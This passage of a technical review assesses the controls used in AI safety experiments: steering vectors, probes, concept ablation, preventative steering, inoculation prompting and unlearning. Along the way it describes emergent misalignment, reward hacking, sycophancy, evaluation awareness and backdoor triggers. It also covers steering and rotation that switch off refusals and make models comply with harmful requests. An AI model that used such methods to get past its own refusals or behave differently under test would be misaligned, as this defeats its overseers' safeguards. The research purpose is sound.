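A steering result depends on the chosen direction if other directions, applied at the same strength, fail to produce it. In most tests that make this comparison, the intended vector beats random ones. But random directions are easy to beat, and few of these tests tried a meaningful but unrelated vector like the vampire vector, so its success may be less unusual than it seems.

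### From labelled pairs to a vector

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts with N pairs of texts. One text in each pair shows the behaviour and the other does not, such as a flattering and a frank answer to the same question. If h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the model's activations on the two texts of pair *i* at some layer, the vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻).

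Researchers then add αv to the activations at that layer, where α sets the strength and the sign.

Averaging the differences between paired activations keeps whatever those differences have in common. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and two pairs differed by (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average is (3, 0), so the part that varies between pairs cancels out. But if every flattering answer were also longer than its partner, the average would reflect length as well as flattery.

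Besides sorting the texts, labels usually influence the choice of layer and strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) made vectors for seven behaviours in four models, using 204 to 900 pairs for each. Raj scanned every layer, tried a range of strengths at the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer where steering most changed the answers to further labelled questions. Raj then chose the strength that gave the largest change without lowering accuracy on general benchmarks too much. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, start from only a written description of the trait, but researchers still choose the layer with the strongest steering effect, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

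The extensive tuning in Raj's experiment did not exaggerate the effect of steering, which raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the questions used for tuning and by 0.124 on new ones. The tuning did favour the real vectors over the placebos, though, because Raj tested the placebos at layers chosen for the real vectors.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
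|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | any push of this size would do | many meaningful directions might work |
| Direction from an unrelated contrast | any difference between real texts would do | a related concept might work as well |
| Direction from shuffled labels | the texts and the recipe are enough without labels | shuffled vectors can still resemble the real one |
| Reversed sign | the effect is a general disturbance | the vector may represent something other than its name |
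| Projecting the direction out | the model doesn't use this direction | other directions may support the same behaviour |

Projecting out a direction *v* of length 1 means replacing *h* with h − (h·v)v, which removes the component of *h* along *v*. This tests whether the direction is necessary for the model to produce the behaviour, while the other controls test whether adding a vector can change it.

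Reversing the sign of a steering vector is easy and can expose a problem that other tests miss. When Raj's models wrote free answers, a language-model judge scored their hallucination, meaning invented content, from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Since both directions had the same effect, the vectors were probably just disturbing the models. Steering for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) passed the same test, with scores of 1.35 for the negative sign, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 for the positive sign.

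### Why a random direction is easy to beat

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with the real direction, so a random control tests only directions nearly perpendicular to it.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from agreeing with a user's mistakes and compared the real vector with 960 others. They adjusted the strengths so that every vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real vector moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities).

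| Type of vector | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Vectors that beat the real one | Vectors with a cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, but within the eight directions of greatest variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The random vectors had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. Since a random vector is as likely to point one way as the other, effects that depend on the sign should cancel out in this average. The remaining effect suggests that disturbing the model in almost any direction made it agree less with mistaken users. The real vector's effect was almost four times as large, and reversing it moved the preference by −3.90.

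The vectors in the second row also used no labels, but they lay in the part of the space where activations vary most. The best 5% of them each had at least 91% of the real vector's effect. Unrelated contrasts like the vampire one probably give vectors of this kind, so they are a stricter baseline than random directions.

A placebo can work without closely resembling the real vector. Placebos with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect on average, even though only about 9% of their squared length lies along its direction. A large steering effect is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the one direction that represents a concept.

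Shuffling the labels also removes less than it seems to. In the two-pair example, swapping the labels of both pairs merely reverses the vector, and swapping neither leaves it alone, so half of the possible shuffles preserve the original line. With more pairs, Luo and colleagues estimate the spread (standard deviation) of the cosine between shuffled and real vectors as

A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(|d_i|),

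where d_i is the difference for pair *i*, u is the real direction with length 1, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. Here A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had a cosine above 0.8 with it. They were nearly the same vector, so their success hardly shows that the labels were unnecessary.

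Raj tested three types of placebo: random vectors, vectors from shuffled labels, and random vectors adjusted to disturb unrelated predictions equally. All three had average effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. But shuffled vectors point backwards as often as forwards, so their average would be near zero even if many of them steered strongly. Comparing the real vector with the strongest placebos is more informative, but Raj had only 20 of each type per setting to estimate how strong those can be.

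A vector can pass all of these tests and still be mislabeled. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user is right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering increased support for the correct answer when the user was wrong. But in three of them, it also reduced support for the correct answer when the user was right, as if the vector made the model contradict people. No placebo vector would have revealed this, because the problem was in what the test questions measured.

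People rated both models' written answers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and did no worse when the user was right, while Qwen3-14B barely changed.

### Refusal and evaluation awareness

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. Two directions define the plane. The first is a refusal direction, which Vu and Nguyen computed from the difference between average activations on 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions. They did this at many points in the network and chose the version most similar to the others. The second direction captures how the refusal direction varies between layers. As the target angle moved through a full circle, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect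 on refusal in five of six models.

This supports the chosen plane, but the random plane was a weak control because rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, such as Qwen2.5-7B, a random plane typically contains √(2/3,584), or 2.4%, of an activation's length, so even a 180-degree rotation moves the activation by less than 5% of its length. The refusal plane probably contains more, since Vu and Nguyen built it from directions along which the activations differ. If so, the two rotations would differ in how far they move the activation, as well as in what their planes represent. A plane built from a contrast unrelated to refusal would be a fairer control.

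The same question arises for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steers six open-weight models along a direction for it and studies their behaviour in natural conversations and in evaluations such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Quiz questions differ from conversations in both format and purpose, so a direction that separates the two might represent either difference. A good placebo would be a vector that separates two formats when neither is a test.

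A written instruction is another useful baseline because it needs no labelled pairs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that produces a marker more often when its prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. Steering vectors did not work as well.

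### When every probe scores 100%

A direction can also serve as a linear probe, like those that detected reward hacking. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to recognise questions that are politically sensitive in China, using 24 such questions and 24 controls. The probes classified all 48 correctly at every layer tested, in all nine models. But probes for food versus technology also scored 100%. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also scored 100% at every layer from the third onwards.

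We can't learn anything about politics from these scores, because the probe could fit almost any labels. Fitting its 4,096 weights to 48 examples means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution for any set of labels as long as no example's activations are a linear combination of the others'.

Held-out categories are a better test. Frank trained the probe on five topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across the eight models. In a similar held-out test, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%. The models therefore seem to represent political sensitivity in general. However, Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4, that layer gave 94.8%, while a band of middle and late layers averaged 78.8%.

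A model might represent a topic along a direction *v* without using that direction to decide how to respond. To test this, Frank subtracted α(h·v)v from the activations. Setting α = 1 removes the component along *v*, but Frank's tests on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20. Most refusals persisted at α = 2 and had stopped by α = 8. At α = 8, the component along *v* is −7 times its original size, so the intervention is closer to steering strongly in the opposite direction than to removing *v*.

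Frank reports that changing the political direction eliminated refusals. Changing sentiment, formality or random directions moved the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points in any of five models. Sentiment and formality directions have meanings of their own, so including them makes this a better comparison than using random directions alone. But some of the counts are very small. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 2 of 48 questions, and the largest change from a control direction was also two answers.

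Qwen3-8B refused more often, in 17 of 72 cases, and control directions changed at most two of those answers. A direction made from a broad set of political topics did only slightly better, reducing refusals by about four percentage points. A direction made from questions about Tiananmen Square stopped all refusals on that topic. However, the model then substituted other events, such as Pearl Harbor, so the direction evidently encoded factual knowledge as well as refusal.

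A proposed check for safety probes uses a true projection to test whether the model's behaviour depends on a direction. It was tried on refusal and sycophancy, using directions from both the average difference and logistic regression. Most of these directions detected the behaviour well, and adding them could change it, but projecting them out sometimes had no effect. In Gemma-2, projecting out the average-difference direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. This can happen when the vector consists largely of a confound such as formality.

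The check computes the vector twice, the second time after removing the direction along which texts with the same label vary most. If the two versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, it keeps the original. Otherwise it uses the corrected one. It then projects the chosen vector out at every token. The probe passes only if the behaviour becomes rarer and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero. In Gemma-2, the corrected vector reduced refusals by 17 points. Across 22 cases, the check identified all 17 in which some direction worked and raised an alarm in the other five. The 0.80 threshold came from the same data, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the check would perform on new models. The procedure also lacks a placebo projection, which would show how much the behaviour changes when researchers remove an unrelated direction.

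### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) uses projection to influence what a model learns. It can be used against *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers can fine-tune the model once and find the directions in which its activations changed. They provide a form of supervision by choosing the directions that seem to represent the unwanted concept. They then repeat the training from the original model with these directions projected out, and stop projecting once training ends.

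CAFT replaces an activation *h* with *h* − P*h*, where P*h* is the part of *h* in the chosen directions. This changes what later layers receive and stops gradients from flowing back through those directions. In a follow-up, Helena Casademunt, one of CAFT's developers, separated the two effects by testing two variants on the models from the original work, a Qwen and a Mistral model. The "detached" variant treats P*h* as a constant when computing gradients, so it changes the activations exactly as CAFT does but lets the full gradient through. The other variant leaves the activations unchanged and blocks only the gradients.

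| Variant | Activations | Gradients | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT | removed | blocked | misalignment fell | misalignment fell |
| Detached projection | removed | not blocked | slightly less effective than CAFT | no reduction |
| Gradient only | not removed | blocked | did not work | most of CAFT's effect |

CAFT worked by changing activations in one model and by blocking gradients in the other. Casademunt suggests that in the first model, removing the directions happened to push the activations towards misalignment during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn misalignment itself. In line with this, steering that model with the negative of the average removed component also worked, while the other model needed the opposite sign. In both models, the steering vector had to be three to five times as large as the average component to get close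 to the full effect. Why blocking gradients was enough in only one model remains an open question.

These variants all use the same directions, so they show how the projection works but not whether other directions would work as well. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used random directions as a control for a similar method. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical responses after a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of "persona" directions. Projecting these out throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

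As with the random plane, a few random directions out of 5,120 contain almost none of a typical activation, and Nadaf did not run a placebo matched for how much of the activation it removed. A steering test on the original model gives better evidence. Adding the persona directions caused as many as 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment.

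The projection also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, though training on harmless data still worked under the same projection. A developer who didn't want the bad advice either could more simply have left those examples out, since the original model's rate of misaligned answers was already 0.0%.

Blocking gradients to the weights had almost no effect in Nadaf's experiment, where 26.6% of answers were misaligned with the block and 26.7% without it. This does not conflict with Casademunt's result, because Casademunt's gradient-only variant instead blocks the signal passing through activations.

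Filtering is no substitute when the aim is to keep the narrow behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained models to give bad advice in one field while trying to prevent misalignment elsewhere. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, to select 20 that could both cause and reverse misalignment when steered. During training, a penalty kept these features from moving in the harmful direction. Averaged over six fields, this reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by about 4%.

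Penalising random features, or the features that had shifted most in an earlier misaligned model, removed only part of the misalignment or none. The comparison with the most-shifted features is particularly useful because these features tend to move during training, which gives the penalty something to act on. Shuffling which direction of movement counted as harmful also weakened the effect. These controls support the claim that the result depends on the selected features, at least for short training runs. When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had started using other features.

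### Preventative steering

Preventative steering, which Ward and colleagues compared with GRAFT, supplies an unwanted trait through a vector during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't have to learn it. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* describes a test in which Qwen2.5-7B learned 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to make things up, so the team added a hallucination vector during training. For comparison, the team also trained a model normally and subtracted the vector during use.

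| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Subtracting the vector in use | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

The last two rows are for the strengths that returned hallucination to its original level. Both methods steered against the same trait, so the timing of the intervention mattered.

The team also trained on data that does not encourage the traits, including medical answers without deliberate mistakes and answers the model had written itself. Preventative steering still lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their normal levels to about zero. It cannot have done this by preventing the model from learning these traits, because the data did not teach them. More likely, the model learned to cancel the added vector, much as GRAFT's retain adapter may have overcorrected for the forget adapter. If training adds αv,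 the weights can learn a shift of roughly −αv, which remains when the team removes the vector.

The follow-up reports no test with a placebo vector. If cancellation is the explanation, an unrelated vector should leave behind an unrelated shift and have little effect on hallucination. This would be easy to check. The follow-up also reports no data-filtering baseline. Filtering would make no sense for the new facts, since the team wanted the model to learn all of them. For the medical data, the set without mistakes shows what filtering with perfect labels could achieve, and ordinary training on it did not induce the traits. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares preventative steering with mixing other examples into the training data, but does not test removing the harmful examples.

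A test with the sign reversed does include a placebo, a random vector of matched size. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), steering a model away from a misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice made the final model more misaligned. Nadaf reports an increase from 24% to 51%, with one training run per condition. The random vector left misalignment at or below its usual level. Cancellation predicts this result, because a model that learns to resist steering away from the persona will shift towards it when the steering stops.

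Preventative steering may work with more than one vector. Casademunt points out that several directions might cause similar misalignment, and that adding any of them during training could remove the model's need to learn it. A good placebo should therefore have no effect on the trait when added to an untrained model. Otherwise, its success would only show that more than one direction can cause the trait.

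## Does an inoculation prompt work because of what it says?

An inoculation prompt works only partly because of what it says. A training prompt that describes an unwanted behaviour usually suppresses that behaviour more than an unrelated prompt does. But in one comparison, a prompt containing a few facts unrelated to the training data produced about two-thirds of the effect.

Inoculation prompting resembles preventative steering but supplies the unwanted trait through an instruction instead of a vector. Researchers add a sentence such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, fine-tune the model on the unchanged answers, and leave the sentence out afterwards. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the technique in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

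### The original experiments

Two teams published the idea in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The "malicious, evil" prompt also sharply reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music.

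Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, used four datasets that each taught a skill together with a bad habit. The habits were writing code that passes only the visible test, rating restaurant reviews highly because they mention ambiance, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced all four without much loss of skill. In the main coding experiment, all the training answers were cheats, but for two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. It had probably learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers.

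### Less left to learn

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula. Let π(y | C) be the untrained model's probability of giving answer *y* in context C, where C₀ is the ordinary prompt and C_s also contains the instruction. The instruction's contribution is

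E = ln π(y | C_s) − ln π(y | C₀).

Training with the instruction present reduces the pressure to make *y* more likely by an amount proportional to E. Suppose training would raise the probability of a malicious answer from 0.01 to 0.8, an increase of 4.4 in log-probability. If the instruction already raises the probability to 0.5, then E is 3.9 and training only has to add the remaining 0.5 in log-probability. An instruction about Spanish does little to make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn to use capitals.

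If this is right, prompts that elicit more of the bad behaviour before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four tests, with values from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth test, on a Qwen model not trained to follow instructions, some inoculation prompts worked well even though none had elicited any cheating before training, which the formula cannot explain.

There is good evidence that a prompt's meaning can matter. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capital letters after "You are Alice". "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as strongly as an explicit instruction did, but only after this training. The words had not changed, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned to associate with them. "You are Alice" worked less well, for unknown reasons.

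### Why any fixed sentence might help

Suppose every example of bad medical advice in a training set begins with "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The model may learn to give bad advice mostly after that sentence, which is called conditionalization. Tests without the sentence will then show little misalignment, even though it has nothing to do with medicine. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) argues that conditionalization explains part of the effect of inoculation prompts.

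If inoculation prompts work through conditionalization, unrelated prompts should suppress traits too, a fixed prompt should suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones, and varying the wording should weaken both effects. Riché and Warncke tested these three predictions in seven setups adapted from the two original papers. The table gives their own assessment of how strong the evidence was.

| Setup | Unrelated prompts suppressed traits | Inoculation also suppressed the wanted trait | Rephrasing restored traits |
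|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs such as French and playfulness | strong | strong | strong |
| Spanish and capitals | no, the opposite | strong | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong | strong |
| Insecure code | moderate | strong | strong |
| Reward hacking | moderate | strong | strong |
| Code that must pass tests | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Abusive Reddit replies | moderate | moderate | inconclusive |

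In the Spanish-and-capitals setup, the unrelated prompts suppressed neither trait and strengthened both on unfamiliar questions, so adding a fixed sentence is not always enough to suppress a trait. The "moderate" results are also less reliable than they seem. Only one unrelated prompt clearly reduced misalignment in the insecure-code setup, and only one partially reduced it in the medical setup. Each condition had a single training run, so either result could be due to chance.

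Better support comes from a comparison without inoculation prompts. In the insecure-code and reward-hacking setups, models trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" showed less misalignment than models trained and tested with the same prompt. Both prompts are neutral, so changing the prompt must have hidden some of the misalignment.

Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with up to several thousand paraphrases. This often restored the wanted trait but usually also brought back some of the unwanted one. With insecure code, it eliminated the benefit of inoculation. The result fits conditionalization, but they acknowledge that varied wording may also slow down genuine inoculation. They could not determine how much each effect contributes, and they still believe that when inoculation works well, it depends mainly on the prompt's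 meaning.

An unrelated prompt can also seem to reduce misalignment selectively when it does not. In the medical and insecure-code setups, Riché and Warncke tested the narrow behaviour on questions from the training data or similar ones, and misalignment on questions far from that data. In those setups, anything that makes a model generalise less will therefore reduce misalignment before it reduces the narrow behaviour.

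### When the prompt describes the whole task

An inoculation prompt can also succeed by preventing learning altogether. If it makes the untrained model give answers just like those in the training data, E is large for everything in those answers, and the model has almost nothing left to learn. The unwanted trait then stays rare, but so does every other trait in the data, as would happen if the learning rate were zero.

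Riché and Warncke call this the optimal-policy confound. They suspect it wherever the prompt directly requested what the dataset taught, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. In their insecure-code setup, the prompt that requested insecure code reduced misalignment, but the one that described general misalignment did not. In the coding-test setup, the prompt that described the full behaviour stopped the model from learning the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one.

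The confound can't explain the main coding result of Wichers and colleagues, because their prompts elicited no cheating from the model used there. It is harder to rule out for their second model, Mixtral. After inoculation, Mixtral solved only slightly more problems than before training, roughly as we would expect if it had learned very little. A good test therefore needs a desired trait that the prompt doesn't mention, such as the capitals in the Spanish example.

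The wording of an inoculation prompt is itself a form of supervision, because whoever writes it has to know what is wrong with the data, and one sentence can replace many labels. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 12,000 coding examples, half of which had insecure code and a secret trigger in the user's message. They inoculated with a prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when the message contains "an unusual token". This largely disabled the trigger, although the prompt did not name it and nobody labelled the poisoned examples. A prompt that called the assistant malicious without mentioning a trigger was much less effective. Writing the effective prompt therefore required knowing that the data contained a backdoor, but not what the trigger was.

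Researchers may also use a detector to choose the prompt, as Ward and colleagues did. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate prompts on the untrained model and keeping the one that elicits the most bad behaviour, which requires some way of recognising that behaviour. They also found that inoculation against sycophancy became much less effective when they changed the first word from "Behave" to "Respond" in a prompt asking the model to treat the user's solution as correct.

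### Comparisons with placebo prompts

Both original papers included placebo prompts, which did badly. In the coding task, Wichers and colleagues tried four instructions unrelated to cheating, including one not to write C#, and all performed much worse than the inoculation prompts. Prompts about shoe size also performed much worse in the restaurant task. Most of their results are averages of at least five training runs, so they are more reliable than results from single runs.

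Tan and colleagues used a more closely matched placebo. Their effective prompt describes a model whose code often contains a subtle error. The placebo, in nearly the same words, describes a model that users often ask for code. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string of characters reduced emergent misalignment. These results need not contradict those of Riché and Warncke, since the models differ and conditionalization may be stronger in some settings than in others.

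*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a study at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of them pretrained on data chosen to encourage good behaviour. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and equivalence tests showed a similar effect in all three models. Prompts that described the trait protected the models more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If conditionalization were the only cause, there would be no protection in that case, because the model would be back in the context where it had learned to misbehave.

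### The prompt as a switch

In August 2026, a partly preregistered experiment compared meaningful and meaningless prompts more directly. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with different training prompts, then tested it on questions unrelated to medicine. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers 3.7% of the time. The last two columns come from a shorter set of eight questions.

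| Training prompt | Misaligned without the prompt | Misaligned with the prompt restored | Untrained model with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | not applicable | not applicable |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 3.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| One of three unrelated facts | 14.3% | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt | 16.7% | not given | not given |

Ordinary fine-tuning added 33.7 percentage points of misalignment. The fixed malicious prompt prevented all of this, and the unrelated facts prevented 23.1 points, or 69%. Paraphrases that kept the malicious prompt's meaning but not its wording prevented 61%. The shares for the unrelated facts and the paraphrases add up to more than 100%, so the effects of fixed wording and meaning must overlap. Still, the malicious prompt reduced misalignment by about 11 points more than the unrelated facts, which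 served as a placebo.

Restoring the malicious prompt brought misalignment back to 36.8%, but the untrained model reached 39.7% with the same prompt, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning added any hidden misalignment. The model trained with unrelated facts, however, acquired a new trigger. It gave misaligned answers 22.6% of the time when prompted with "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all" and 22.9% of the time with a sentence claiming the opposite. Five facts it had never seen in training, such as the number of keys on a piano, had a similar effect, while the untrained model gave no misaligned answers with those five.

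The meaningless prompt was therefore less effective and more dangerous. System prompts often contain facts, such as the date or a product description, and any of them might trigger the misalignment. An instruction to use complete sentences didn't trigger it, so the model may have been responding specifically to statements of fact, but no other instruction was tested. The model trained with the malicious prompt had a misalignment rate of 0.3% or below with the two new facts it was given.

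The researcher also measured a direction in the model's activations associated with misalignment. Among models that behaved equally badly, the meaning of the training prompt made no difference to how much of this signal remained. Models trained with meaningful and meaningless prompts both moved about halfway back towards the misaligned model when those prompts were restored. This suggests that the training prompts had switched off much of the misalignment rather than prevented it, at least in this one model and dataset.

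Other experiments find that inoculated behaviour can return. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked at nearly 100% with the inoculation instruction and almost never without it. Some of that may be simple obedience, as with the malicious prompt. More worryingly, Tan and colleagues found that the benign prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in models trained on insecure code, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports misalignment under benign system prompts in inoculated GPT-4.1 models.

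The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to whether it will act as a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri et al., 2026) compared many test prompts with the original inoculation context. In the smaller of the two models tested, similarity between the model's internal activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment returned, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. For writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. The model may therefore respond similarly to prompts that a person would consider different.

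### Inoculation without words

An inoculation adapter serves the same purpose as an inoculation prompt, but without a prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. They then discard the first adapter. This method still requires supervision because somebody must collect examples of the trait, but those examples don't have to resemble the later training data.

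Across nine setups, adapters suppressed unwanted traits more than prompts did on average, but they also preserved less of the wanted trait, and the confidence intervals were wide. Two placebos show that the adapter's content matters. A random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in several setups, but much less than the real one, and it also weakened the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues think the unrelated adapter's effect may be conditionalization on the adapter's presence. As with steering vectors, the unrelated adapter is a stricter control than the random one.

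Adapters also worked on traits that prompts could not elicit, such as hate speech that the model refused to write or a cipher it did not know. Inoculation prompts did not suppress either trait, though they should have helped if any fixed sentence were enough.

These results also weaken the explanation that an inoculation prompt helps by telling the model that its training environment is flawed and that exploiting it is expected. An adapter supplies the trait directly, without any such message, and that seems to be enough in fine-tuning. But explaining the situation may matter more in reinforcement learning.

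Riché and colleagues trained with the basic adapter in three setups where inoculation prompts had created unexpected triggers, and they found no new triggers. Versions with learned gates preserved more of the wanted trait but created some new triggers.

### Labelling the safe examples

Ordinary inoculation gives every example the same prompt, so the training data has no examples of how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation. A filter picks out examples that it classifies with high confidence as free of the unwanted trait. These receive varied prompts that don't request the trait, including some that forbid it, and everything else receives the inoculation prompt. In a typical run, 250 safe examples, each repeated about five times, fill 1,250 of 5,000 training positions.

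The method now has labels that ordinary inoculation lacks, so the fair comparison is with other uses of the same safe examples. Across six setups, Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two:

- **Inoculating everything.** They repeated the safe examples just as often but gave them the inoculation prompt too. This improved on ordinary inoculation, but stratified inoculation suppressed the unwanted trait better and kept more of the wanted one.
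- **Filtering.** They trained only on the small safe set. The model learned much less of the wanted trait, and training for longer damaged the quality of its answers.

The extra labels therefore helped most when they determined which prompt each example received. With a full-sized set of safe examples, filtering left less of the unwanted trait than stratified inoculation did, so stratified inoculation is most useful when safe data is scarce.

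When the team simulated filter errors by putting answers with the unwanted trait among the safe examples, the trait increasingly appeared under ordinary prompts. Inoculating safe answers by mistake did little harm, even though a 10% error rate in the typical run means 375 of these mistakes and only 125 of the first kind. Dymkiewicz and colleagues recommend inoculating every uncertain example. But they introduced the errors at random and did not test a real classifier, which might consistently miss subtle cases.

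Stratified inoculation leaves the original prompt as a trigger that any user can type. Africa and Holmes try to prevent this by replacing the English prompt with a new token. They teach the untrained model what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait, and remove the token before deployment. In Qwen trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 32% of the time with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with the token.

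A control token whose meaning the model was never taught was easier to exploit, since typing a look-alike brought the trait back. Africa and Holmes conclude that the trained token leaves the trait in the model but makes it one that ordinary text rarely triggers. An automated search with access to the model's weights could still recover the trait almost fully in one of three models and about half as far in another. The method also failed against sycophancy and harassment.

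## Has an unlearned model lost knowledge, or is a filter catching the questions?

The usual tests of unlearning often cannot distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from a filter that detects the topic, because both can score equally well. Stricter tests suggest that popular methods such as RMU mostly train a model to answer badly when it detects the topic, and leave much of the knowledge in its weights.

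### What the benchmarks measure

Ideally, an unlearned model would behave like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this true forgetting and puts it at the top of a three-level scale. The lowest level is behavioural suppression, where the model stops giving the information when asked ordinary questions but may still hold it. The survey places most gradient-based methods at this level.

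Researchers usually test unlearning by asking questions about a *forget set*, the material to remove, and a *retain set*, the material to keep. "Who's Harry Potter?" uses 300 questions about the novels, and GPT-4 rates how much knowledge of the novels each answer seems to show. TOFU has 4,000 questions about invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because nobody else has written about these authors, researchers can easily train a comparison model on data that doesn't mention them.

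In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They used MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to check what else a model loses in unlearning. They wanted unlearned models to be safe even when someone gets past the models' refusals, because the hazardous knowledge would be gone.

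Accuracy on such questions cannot show that. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and a filter recognises a share *r* of them and replaces the answer with a random choice from the four options. The accuracy becomes

(1 − r)a + 0.25r.

If the filter recognises every question, the system scores 25%, like a model that never knew the subject, although its knowledge is intact.

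### Filters and prompts as baselines

The filter baseline comes from *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), in which Thaker, Maurya and colleagues tried to match unlearning methods without changing the model's weights. Their filters check questions or answers while the model is in use, unlike the data filtering in earlier sections, which removes samples before training.

On TOFU, they compared several ways of deciding which answers to withhold. Each cell of the table shows the share of forget questions the system declined, followed by the share of retain questions it answered correctly.

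| Forget set | Matching author names | Trained linear classifier | Asking Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
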